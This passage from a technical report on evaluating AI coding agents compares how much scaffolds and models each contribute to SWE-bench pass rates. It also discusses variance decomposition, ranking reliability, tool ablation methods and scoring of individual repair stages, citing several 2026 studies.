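The choice of scaffolds is a more serious objection. The 0.9-point gap is between OpenHands and a scaffold from the company Sonar, because the data include no run of Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent. The last step in the series therefore compares a different pair of scaffolds from the first two steps. Claude 4 Sonnet also has a wider gap than 3.8 points. It scored 76.8% in a scaffold from another company, EPAM, which is 10.2 points above its score in SWE-agent.

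Other studies found large gaps with newer models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models from 2026 in three scaffolds of their own design, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold did not retry after tool errors, check results or compress old text. The full one did all three and could also return to an earlier state when a run went wrong. The paper also cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests many models in more than one scaffold. The table shows these gaps alongside the Claude series and the widest gap from Dan and colleagues' scaffold experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

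| Model | Scaffolds compared | Pass rates | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, OpenHands | 33.6%, 53.0% | 19.4 | 0.80 | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, OpenHands | 66.6%, 70.4% | 3.8 | 0.18 | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, EPAM | 66.6%, 76.8% | 10.2 | 0.51 | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands, Sonar | 78.3%, 79.2% | 0.9 | 0.05 | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
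| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist, SWE-agent | 34%, 68% | 34 | 1.42 | Zhang and colleagues, from HAL |
| GLM-5.1 | Minimal, full | 52.5%, 65.5% | 13.0 | 0.54 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Inkling | Pi, OpenCode | 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 | Dan and colleagues |

Inkling's gap is only 7.5 points, but in log-odds it is nearly as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, has the largest gap, though it was measured on only 50 tasks. HAL Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, seems poorly suited to software repair.

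These results fit a narrower claim than Mehtiyev and Assunção's. Strong models score about the same in several good scaffolds, but a poor or unsuitable scaffold can still lower their scores a lot. Evidence from prompts also supports this. SWE-agent gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives it 5,602, including a workflow in eight phases. The instructions affected which tools the agents used, but the agents did almost the same amount of checking, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per attempt. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the longer instructions came with slightly longer runs (a median of 60 steps against 56) and a score only 3.8 points higher. A strong model may follow a sensible routine without being told to. But the two scaffolds also have different tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

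### Whether the model decides which tasks an agent solves

Two agents can have the same pass rate but solve different tasks, so Mehtiyev and Assunção counted the tasks on which two agents both succeeded or both failed. Agents with the same model in different scaffolds agreed on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents with different models in the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 85% of tasks for SWE-agent and 66% to 88% for OpenHands. Mehtiyev and Assunção take this as confirmation that the model is the main influence on which tasks an agent solves.

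Some agreement is inevitable. Two agents that each solve 79% of tasks at random would agree on two thirds of them. If the pass rates are *p* and *q*, the agreement expected by chance is

*E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

and Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the observed agreement *A* fills:

κ = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with pass rates of 33.6% and 53.0%, *E* is 49% and κ is 0.43. For Claude 4 Sonnet, κ is between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on which level of agreement belongs to which pair of scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 0.79. The increase from one generation to the next therefore doesn't just come from higher pass rates.

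The contrast with agents that share a scaffold is less well supported. If two agents solve fractions *p* and *q* of the tasks, they can agree on at most 1 − |*p* − *q*| of them. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 66.6%, so they could agree on at most 48.5%. The low figures for shared scaffolds come largely from pairing models of very unequal strength. At the high end, one pair of models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks. Their κ is between 0.68 and 0.76, whichever two models they were, which is about the same as for Claude 4 Sonnet in different scaffolds.

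Similar ability may explain much of the agreement between agents that share a model, since most agents solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. A fairer test would compare pairs of agents that share a model with pairs that share a scaffold, using pairs whose pass rates are equally close. It would also run a single agent repeatedly, to show how much of the remaining disagreement between agents that share a model is due to chance and how much to the scaffold.

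The paired test from the previous section also applies here. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed on 71% of the 500 tasks, so they differed on about 145. Since OpenHands solved 97 more tasks overall, it alone must have solved about 121 of those, and SWE-agent alone about 24. The 19.4-point gap is therefore more than eight standard errors from zero. The two Claude Opus 4.5 agents differed on only about 35 tasks, and their gap of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.2 points.

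### Why studies divide the credit differently

Researchers who compare more than two models or scaffolds often divide the variance of the results (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts associated with the task, the model, the scaffold, the interaction and everything else. Published estimates of these parts seem to contradict each other.

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task accounted for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on HAL in *Just a Wrapper?* and found that scaffolds explained more than models did. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. Changing the model moved the pass rate by up to 51.5 points in SWE-agent and 31.5 in OpenHands, while they estimated the scaffold's effect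 at 19.4 points or less.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Three recent models, each in the same three scaffolds | Whether each run solved its task | Task far ahead, then model, then scaffold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, usually in a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark | Log-odds of the score, after accounting for price and benchmark | Scaffold ahead of model |
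| Mehtiyev and Assunção | 14 models of very different strength in 8 scaffolds, with many combinations missing | Pass rate, and agreement on tasks | Model ahead of scaffold |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Dan and colleagues' percentages are shares of the variance in single-run outcomes. Whether one run succeeds depends mostly on the task and on variation between runs, so every other share must be small. A pass rate averages over hundreds of tasks, which removes most of that variation. If we instead divide up the variance among their nine pass rates, the model accounts for 80%, the interaction for 11% and the scaffold for 9%, compared with 0.3% for the same scaffolds in single runs.

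Gundlach and colleagues measured performance for a given price. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, then checked whether adding the scaffold or the model improved the prediction more. This comparison is useful to a buyer, but it can understate the model's effect. If a stronger model costs five times as much to run and scores ten points higher, an analysis that controls for price may attribute much of that gain to the price. The same can happen to a scaffold that succeeds by using more tokens. Scaffolds can also differ in cost at the same accuracy, and in the most extreme cases a specialised scaffold matched the general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

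Another analysis of HAL suggests how much depends on such choices. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used individual results from 29,923 runs and did not control for price. They estimated the typical difference between scaffolds at 0.79 in log-odds and between models at 0.78. The 95% interval is much wider for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) than for models (0.52 to 1.07). They found it equally likely that scaffolds vary more than models and that models vary more than scaffolds.

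The range of models matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that differed a great deal:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. The authors don't claim that this ratio is universal, and restrict their argument to models of comparable ability on long tasks. With the pass rates apportioned in the same way, the three grids look like this:

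| Pass rates compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção: two Claude models in SWE-agent and OpenHands | 76% | 16% | 7% |
| Dan and colleagues: three models in three scaffolds | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues: three models in three scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The first and last rows come from the same benchmark. Choosing different agents from Mehtiyev and Assunção's data can even reverse the first result. In OpenHands, GPT-5 scored 71.8% and Claude 4 Sonnet 70.4%, a difference of 1.4 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's score varied by 10.2 points among the three scaffolds that ran it. Someone who looked only at those four agents would conclude that the scaffold matters more than the model.

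Comparing ranges also makes whichever component has more versions in the data look more important. The 51.5-point gap in SWE-agent is between the best and worst of six models, while each scaffold gap comes from two or three scaffolds. Even if models and scaffolds varied equally, the best and worst of six would usually be further apart than the best and worst of two.

When all scores are close to 100%, differences between models and between scaffolds can only be small. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in every scaffold. The third model, Inkling, scored between 84.1% and 91.6% and accounts for most of the model's 80% share of the variation. Without Inkling, the model's share falls to 33% and the scaffold's is 17%. The other half is interaction between model and scaffold, but much of that is probably noise, because the highest and lowest of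 the remaining scores differ by only 2.1 points.

Even when pass rates are near the ceiling, the scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, where its pass rate was slightly higher. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. An evaluator who recorded only pass rates would have concluded that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered for either model.

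The last source of disagreement is which scaffolds a study includes. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with HAL Generalist, and they note that many would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. Most of HAL's scaffolds were also each made for a single benchmark and appear only there, so it is hard to separate the effect of a good scaffold from that of an easy benchmark. To avoid crediting scaffolds for easy benchmarks, they attributed as much of the variation in scores as they could to the benchmark before adding other factors.

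Each percentage from these studies therefore describes the variation among the particular agents chosen for comparison, not how important models or scaffolds are in general. To explain a rise over time, the useful comparison is between the models and scaffolds that people actually used at its start and end. Mehtiyev and Assunção's square comes closest to that. In it, the model accounts for about two thirds of the rise (68% when averaged over both orders, whether in points or in log-odds), but the square covers only two scaffolds and one step between models.

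### Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

An evaluator can measure the effect of the scaffold alone by running one model in successive versions of it, without testing every combination of models and scaffolds. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports such an experiment with 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent's quality rose and fell although the model never changed, and the researchers traced the shifts to particular edits in the scaffold's code. They argue that users who notice an agent getting worse after an update tend to blame the model when the scaffold is at fault.

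With only 50 tasks, though, luck can change the score considerably. If an agent solves 12 of the tasks only half the time and gets the same result every time on the rest, its score will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs. If someone ran 35 identical releases once each, the best would on average beat the worst by about 15 points. Linking a fall in the score to a particular edit is therefore convincing only if repeated runs show the same fall, or if undoing the edit reverses it.

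Scaffolds can change very quickly. The same researchers studied the histories of five widely used ones, including OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, and found release rates of more than two a day. A scaffold's name is therefore not enough to identify what an evaluator tested. Two "OpenHands" scores obtained six months apart may come from very different software, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons compiled from leaderboards.

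Another way to hold the model fixed is to run it in both a plain scaffold and its developer's own product. Zhang and colleagues relay several such comparisons. On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. The 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in the standard scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. In independent tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found that scores differed between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

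These gaps are upper estimates of what the software itself contributes, because a developer's run may also use a larger token budget, a higher reasoning setting or several attempts. On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, a scaffold that searches the project history more thoroughly could also have gained points by copying fixes from it. Developers may train a model inside their own scaffold, and then part of its advantage there comes from training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the very strong results of Claude models in Claude Code on HAL, but they can't confirm it from their data.

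Scaffolds sometimes score differently for reasons unrelated to how well they support the model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different copy of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the grader used. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed, so the researchers counted those runs as failures. They also had to repair some task environments before the two scaffolds would install. Before interpreting a gap, it is worth checking that each scaffold works in every environment, for example by having it submit a known correct fix.

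### How many scaffolds a ranking of models needs

When the best scaffold differs from model to model, the models' ranking depends on which scaffold the evaluator chose. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.4 is first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. They count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap places between two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

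HAL has more data on this, though much of it comes from outside software repair. Gundlach and colleagues report that on GAIA, a benchmark of general research and office tasks, two randomly chosen models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, models that ranked higher in one specialised scaffold tended to rank lower in Claude Code.

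Hardy and colleagues turned this problem into a calculation. They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = *V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*t* + *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*s* + *V*<sub>R</sub>/(*ts*)),

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance of the models' abilities, averaged over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. *V*<sub>MT</sub> measures how much a model's advantage changes from task to task, *V*<sub>MS</sub> how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and *V*<sub>R</sub> is the remaining variation. A scaffold that helps all models equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves their order unchanged. A reliability of 1 means that the measured ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds, and 0 means that it contains no information about the models.

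More tasks reduce the second and fourth terms of the denominator but do not change *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*s*. For a typical benchmark, the central estimates from Hardy and colleagues' analysis of all nine HAL benchmarks are about 0.88 for *V*<sub>M</sub>, 0.77 for *V*<sub>MT</sub>, 0.43 for *V*<sub>MS</sub> and 3.29 for *V*<sub>R</sub>. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.63. An unlimited number of tasks in the same scaffold would raise it only to 0.67. Running half the tasks in two scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives 0.74. The estimates have wide margins of error, but Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed each benchmark separately. With the scaffolds HAL currently uses, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.10.

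Reliability also depends on what the ranking is meant to compare. Hardy and colleagues estimate that reliability on the nine benchmarks is between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. A company choosing an agent can therefore trust such a leaderboard much more than a researcher comparing models can.

In their analysis, a scaffold's effect also varied somewhat more from task to task than a model's did, with a probability of 84%. A new scaffold can therefore leave the pass rate almost unchanged while the agent solves a different set of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Mehtiyev and Assunção's view that the model determines which tasks an agent solves, though most of the HAL benchmarks don't involve repairing software.

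For software repair, HAL has results for too few models in more than one scaffold to separate the model's effect on scores from the scaffold's. On its 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Hardy and colleagues had data for only 26 of the 48 possible combinations of 24 models and two scaffolds. Nearly every model ran in just one scaffold, so no statistical method can reliably estimate how it would have performed in the other.

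## Removing tools and components on software tasks

A difference in score between two scaffolds doesn't show which of their parts caused it. To find out what one part contributes, an evaluator can run an ablation, which means removing or changing only that part and measuring how much the score changes.

### Running an ablation

The evaluator first chooses a baseline agent to compare the altered version with. It should be one that people use and that works properly, because almost any addition will improve a badly built agent.

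The next step is to change only one thing, which is harder than it sounds. If the evaluator removes the file editor but the prompt still describes it, the agent will waste steps calling a tool that no longer exists. The evaluator should also remove the sentences about the editor and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The evaluator also needs to know what the agent can still do. An agent that loses its search tool but keeps a shell can search with `grep`, a standard program that finds text in files. The ablation then measures how much better the search tool is than `grep`, and the evaluator learns little about the value of searching.

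Both versions need the same budget, and the type of budget can affect the result. A tool that combines five operations in one call helps a lot under a limit of 50 steps but may not help at all under a limit on tokens. The cost of each run is therefore worth recording along with the pass rate.

Finally, the evaluator runs each version several times on the same tasks and pairs the results by task, as in the paired test for single runs. If *a<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* are the two versions' success rates on task *t*, the difference is *d<sub>t</sub>* = *a<sub>t</sub>* − *b<sub>t</sub>*. The effect of the change is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

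SE = SD(*d*)/√*n*,

where SD is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of tasks. Three runs on each of 100 tasks don't count as 300 independent results, because runs on the same task tend to end the same way. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, followed this procedure and report that pairing made several inconclusive differences significant.

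Many ablations find no significant difference, but the removed component may still have an effect. Suppose an evaluator runs each version once on 100 tasks and the outcome changes on 15 of them. The standard error of the difference in scores is nearly 4 points, so the experiment could easily miss a loss of 5 points.

### Removing one part, adding one part, or testing every combination

A hypothetical agent has two tools for navigating a project, a keyword search and a map that lists the functions in each file. It has no shell, so without these tools it has to guess which files to open.

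| Tools available | Tasks solved (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Search only | 57% |
| Map only | 58% |
| Both | 60% |

Removing the search from the full agent lowers its score by 2 points, and removing the map lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it to 20%. Removing one tool has little effect because the other can do its job. Someone who saw only the first two results might decide that neither tool matters and delete both.

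Adding parts to the bare agent gives the opposite impression. The search alone adds 37 points and the map alone adds 38, but together they add only 40. Averaging over the two orders, as with the model and the scaffold, gives the search 19.5 points and the map 20.5. When two parts need each other, as in the earlier example of fault-finding and code-writing, removing one overstates its contribution and adding it alone understates it.

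Removing one part at a time shows whether an existing agent could do without that part, while adding one at a time shows which to build first. Only testing every combination reveals how the parts interact, but that soon takes too many runs. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to remove each part on its own, and then remove together all the parts that do the same job.

### Purpose-built commands against a plain shell

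Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known tool ablation for software repair in *SWE-agent*. They found that GPT-4 Turbo struggled to use an ordinary Linux shell, so they designed simpler commands for it. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would break the code. The search commands list at most 50 matches, and if there are more, they return a message requesting a narrower query.

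They tested these commands on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes, with a limit of $4 per task. They report a gain of 10.7 points over an agent with only a shell. However, SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration of a solved task, and that shell agent's prompt didn't. Their other results allow a fairer comparison:

| | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
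| Plain shell | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent's commands | 16.3% | 18.0% |

The commands added 9.0 points without the demonstration and 7.0 with it. Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the full agent at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Pass rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax checker | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
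| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Full history kept, instead of shortening old outputs | 15.0% | 3.0 |

Each percentage point is only three tasks. If we treat the scores as independent samples, each loss has a standard error of about 3 points, and only the losses from removing the edit command and from the one-at-a-time search are more than twice that. The agent could still use `grep` without the search commands, so the small loss from removing them doesn't mean that searching was unimportant.

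Agents with the one-at-a-time search scored 3.7 points lower than agents with no search commands. They tended to step through every match, which could use up their budget. The gap might be due to chance, but the transcripts make this explanation plausible.

With only the edit command removed, the agent scored 10.3%, slightly below the plain-shell agent, which had none of the special commands. The other commands therefore seem to have helped little without a good way to edit. Editing was difficult for GPT-4 Turbo even with the special command, with at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs on the full SWE-bench.

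Newer models do well without purpose-built commands. In mini-swe-agent, which offers only a shell, Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and Kimi K3 later solved nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The task sets differ, so we can't subtract the 11.0% from either score. The most likely explanation is that newer models can edit and search reliably through a shell, so they no longer need the help that GPT-4 Turbo needed in 2024.

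### Letting the model build its own tools

Current models can also write such commands themselves. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions to mini-swe-agent for creating tools, which are scripts that the model writes and then runs. It also adds a message after every step asking the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

The model wrote an editing script that gives a warning when it can't find the text to replace. The standard shell command for this, `sed`, reports success even if it has changed nothing. The script was similar to SWE-agent's edit command, which gives feedback after each edit. Another script displayed library catalogue records in a readable form, which helped with one particular bug but which nobody would include in a general scaffold.

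On SWE-bench Verified, the additions raised GPT-5 mini from 59.8% to 63.0%, GPT-5 from 65.0% to 68.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70.6% to 75.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 77.4%. If we treat the scores as separate samples, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so none is convincing by itself, but all four scores rose.

It is less clear whether the tools caused these gains. Xia and colleagues reused published baseline scores where possible instead of running mini-swe-agent again, so the runs may also differ in other ways. The message after every step also prompts the model to think about its progress, which could help even if the model never built a tool. An evaluator could separate these effects by using a similar message that doesn't mention tools.

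Xia and colleagues describe the results as better on stronger models, but the models with the lowest and highest baseline scores both gained 3.2 points. All four models write code well. A model that often writes faulty code could waste its budget on tools that don't work, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that models weaker than these would benefit.

### Restricting current agents to running code

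Yang, Yu and Desell instead removed tools from two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent in three versions. One had all its usual tools, another had a shell and read-only tools for browsing files, and the third had only a tool that runs Python or shell code and keeps its variables between calls.

The agents attempted 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computation tasks, such as processing a dataset, that the researchers wrote. Each task was run three times. To prevent copying, the researchers deleted the project history and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished. The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two.

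| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Repair | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Repair | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is significant, but the estimates aren't precise enough to rule out small effects. In the repair tasks with Claude Code, all nine runs had the same outcome on 74 of the 100 tasks. If the two versions differed by just one run in three on each of the other 26, the standard error would be 1.7 points, so a true loss of 5 points would still be consistent with the result.

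The restriction helped Codex on repairs because the model could combine several operations in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and its scripts could limit how much text it had to read. Claude Code had more trouble on repairs because it had to write a script for every edit, while its usual edit tool needs only the old and new text. It wrote about 40% more output, and the increase grew with the size of the edits. Much of the extra cost came from tasks the agents failed. On the 49 tasks that every version usually solved, the code-only version cost only 4.1% more.

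Codex had no setting to turn off its patch tool, so the researchers told the model in the prompt not to use it, and the Codex results depend on the model following that instruction. In 110 transcripts per version, the model used the patch tool 344 times with no restriction, 7 times in the shell version and 4 times in the code-only version. The instruction worked well, but this check wouldn't show whether the prompt affected anything else.

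### Taking away the ability to run the project's code

Both restricted versions could still run code, which is usually considered the main advantage of an agent over a model that writes a patch in one attempt. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run*, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and Verified. In the strictest version, they told agents not to run tests or project scripts, and they didn't install the software the project needs. The agents could still search, read and edit files, and run simple Python commands.

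Under this ban, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63% of tasks, compared with 64% without it, and used 56% fewer tokens. Across Claude Code and Codex, the ban lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, a net loss of 5 successes in 400 pairs of runs. The drop was not statistically significant. If the outcome changed in 40 of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4.

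These agents often ran tests when allowed to, but the tests often missed what was wrong. Lin and colleagues found that in 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed cases, the patch had passed the agent's own checks.

Contamination could also explain why the ban had so little effect, since a model that remembers the fix doesn't need to test it. To check this, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They say its training data ends before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It solved 10% of tasks with or without the ban. However, the fixes were public long before Verified appeared, so the model could still have seen them. Its score was also so low that the ban had little room to reduce it. The ablation would be more convincing on new tasks, and on bugs that are hard to understand without running the program.

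The open model did best when it could run code only once. Its context window held only about 65,000 tokens, so long test outputs may have crowded out more useful text. A tool that helps in small amounts can therefore do harm if its use isn't limited.

### A test of every combination

None of these experiments tested every combination of an agent's components, but *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did so for five: tool use, planning instructions, memory, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts to reflect on the last step. It used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, not software tasks.

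With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the agent with all five components scored lower than a simpler agent on both benchmarks. HotpotQA scores answers from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlap with the correct answer. Over ten repetitions, the agent with only tool use averaged 0.233 and the full agent averaged 0.177. On GSM8K, the best agent combined tool use, reasoning and reflection and solved 43% of the problems, while the full agent solved 24% and the agent with only tool use solved 22%.

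Choosing the best of many combinations favours those that scored well by chance. In the run that covered all 32 combinations, tool use alone scored 0.284 on HotpotQA, well above its later average. It still beat the full agent in eight of the ten repetitions, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap. The output limits may also have contributed. The model had at most four steps of 256 tokens each, and planning, reasoning and reflecting could leave too little room for solving the problem.

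The effect of a component depended on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 for the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by the same amount for the 70-billion-parameter version. Each result comes from a single repetition. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every reported combination that included tool use. Conclusions from an ablation on a small model can therefore be wrong for a larger one.

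Liu also tested whether predicting the small model's HotpotQA scores requires interactions between components. Adding up a fixed effect for each component explained 92% of the variance, and including pairwise interactions made predictions for left-out combinations worse. Much of that fit probably comes from tool use, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. An effect this large can hide smaller interactions, and some components lowered scores in one combination but raised them in another. Software tasks need their own test of this kind, because planning a repair across several files is very different from planning the answer to a short question.

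### When the agent takes a different route

An agent that loses a tool changes how it works. It may search more widely, write longer scripts or read fewer files, so an ablation compares two strategies as well as two sets of tools. The pass rate can therefore stay the same even when most of the agent's behavior changes.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents six sets of tools that could all do roughly the same things. One was a plain shell. Four others added simple search and edit commands, a search that accepts plain English, a place to record hypotheses, or a notepad, and the last replaced the shell with Python. Three models each attempted 65 recent repair tasks ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in total.

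For each model, pass rates were similar with every set of tools, but the agents worked differently. Plain-English search led agents to explore over 11% more files, though some were irrelevant. Agents that worked in Python got similar results with up to 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. The notepad and the record of hypotheses made little difference, since the models could already write such notes in their ordinary text.

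The simple search and edit commands made agents succeed more consistently. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of *k* attempts. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, pass^9 rose from 2.0% with the plain shell to 9.4%, or about five more of the 65 tasks. Consistency can improve without much change in the pass rate. An agent that solves each of two tasks half the time has the same pass rate as one that always solves the first and never the second, but it will almost never solve either task nine times in a row. The two stronger models gained only one to three points, which fits the idea that purpose-built commands matter most for models that often make small mistakes.

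Larger differences in tools and scaffolds can also affect success. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard, which involves rerunning papers' code. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's tools were sufficient, but GPT-5.4 used them much less successfully.

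The failures also differed. In CORE-Agent, 14 of 26 failures came from calculating the wrong quantity. In OpenCode, none of the 20 failures did, and most came from software that wouldn't install or from repeated repairs until time ran out. The scaffolds differed in more than their tools and didn't all run the same models, so Nadgir and colleagues' comparison isn't a clean ablation. It does show why evaluators should check what an agent did without a tool before they decide how much the tool matters.

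### Familiar tools and earlier agents

Training can exaggerate a tool's importance. If a model was trained with a particular edit command, removing the command takes away both a useful function and a practised habit, so the score may fall much more than it would for a model that had never used the command. Evaluators could test this by replacing the tool with one that does the same job but has a different name and input format. Since the function is still available, a fall in the score would show how much depends on familiarity.

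An ablation of a current agent also can't show why it scores higher than an earlier one. Removing a special edit command might make no difference to a model that edits well through a shell, but it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points. Someone who tested only the current model could wrongly conclude that better editing tools had never contributed to the rise. Measuring their contribution requires running both the old and new models with and without the tools. Yang and colleagues have already run the old model with SWE-agent's commands and with the plain shell. A current model would still need to be run both ways on the same 300 tasks.

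## Separating code writing from finding the fault and checking the fix

Removing a tool shows whether an agent needs it, but not which part of the job the agent finds hard. To find out, evaluators can divide a software task into four stages: finding the relevant code, understanding the fault, writing the change and testing it. Agents often move back and forth between these stages. In the calendar repair, the script that reproduced the crash helped the agent find the fault and, later, test the fix.

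### Scoring one stage at a time

Evaluators can watch how an agent handles a stage, or supply the correct answer to that stage and measure how much the pass rate rises.

| Stage | What to look for in the transcript | What to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the code | Whether the agent read the files it needed | The right files or lines |
| Understanding the fault | Whether it changed the part of the program that causes the problem | The function calls that led to the error, or a clearer statement of what the code should do |
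| Writing the change | Whether its edits apply and leave valid code | Nothing, since the answer would be the fix itself |
| Testing the change | Whether its own tests catch wrong fixes | The correct tests |

Finding the code is the easiest stage to score from a transcript. Recall is the share of the needed files that the agent found, and precision is the share of the files it picked that were needed. Suppose a repair needs two files and the agent picks four, including one of the two. Its recall *R* is 50% and its precision *P* is 25%. Its combined score, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is 33%. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) counts a file as needed if the human fix changed it. This rule is easy to automate, but it leaves out files that a programmer needs to read but doesn't need to change. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes 50 cases in which no file in the project is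 relevant, so an agent that always returns something will fail them.

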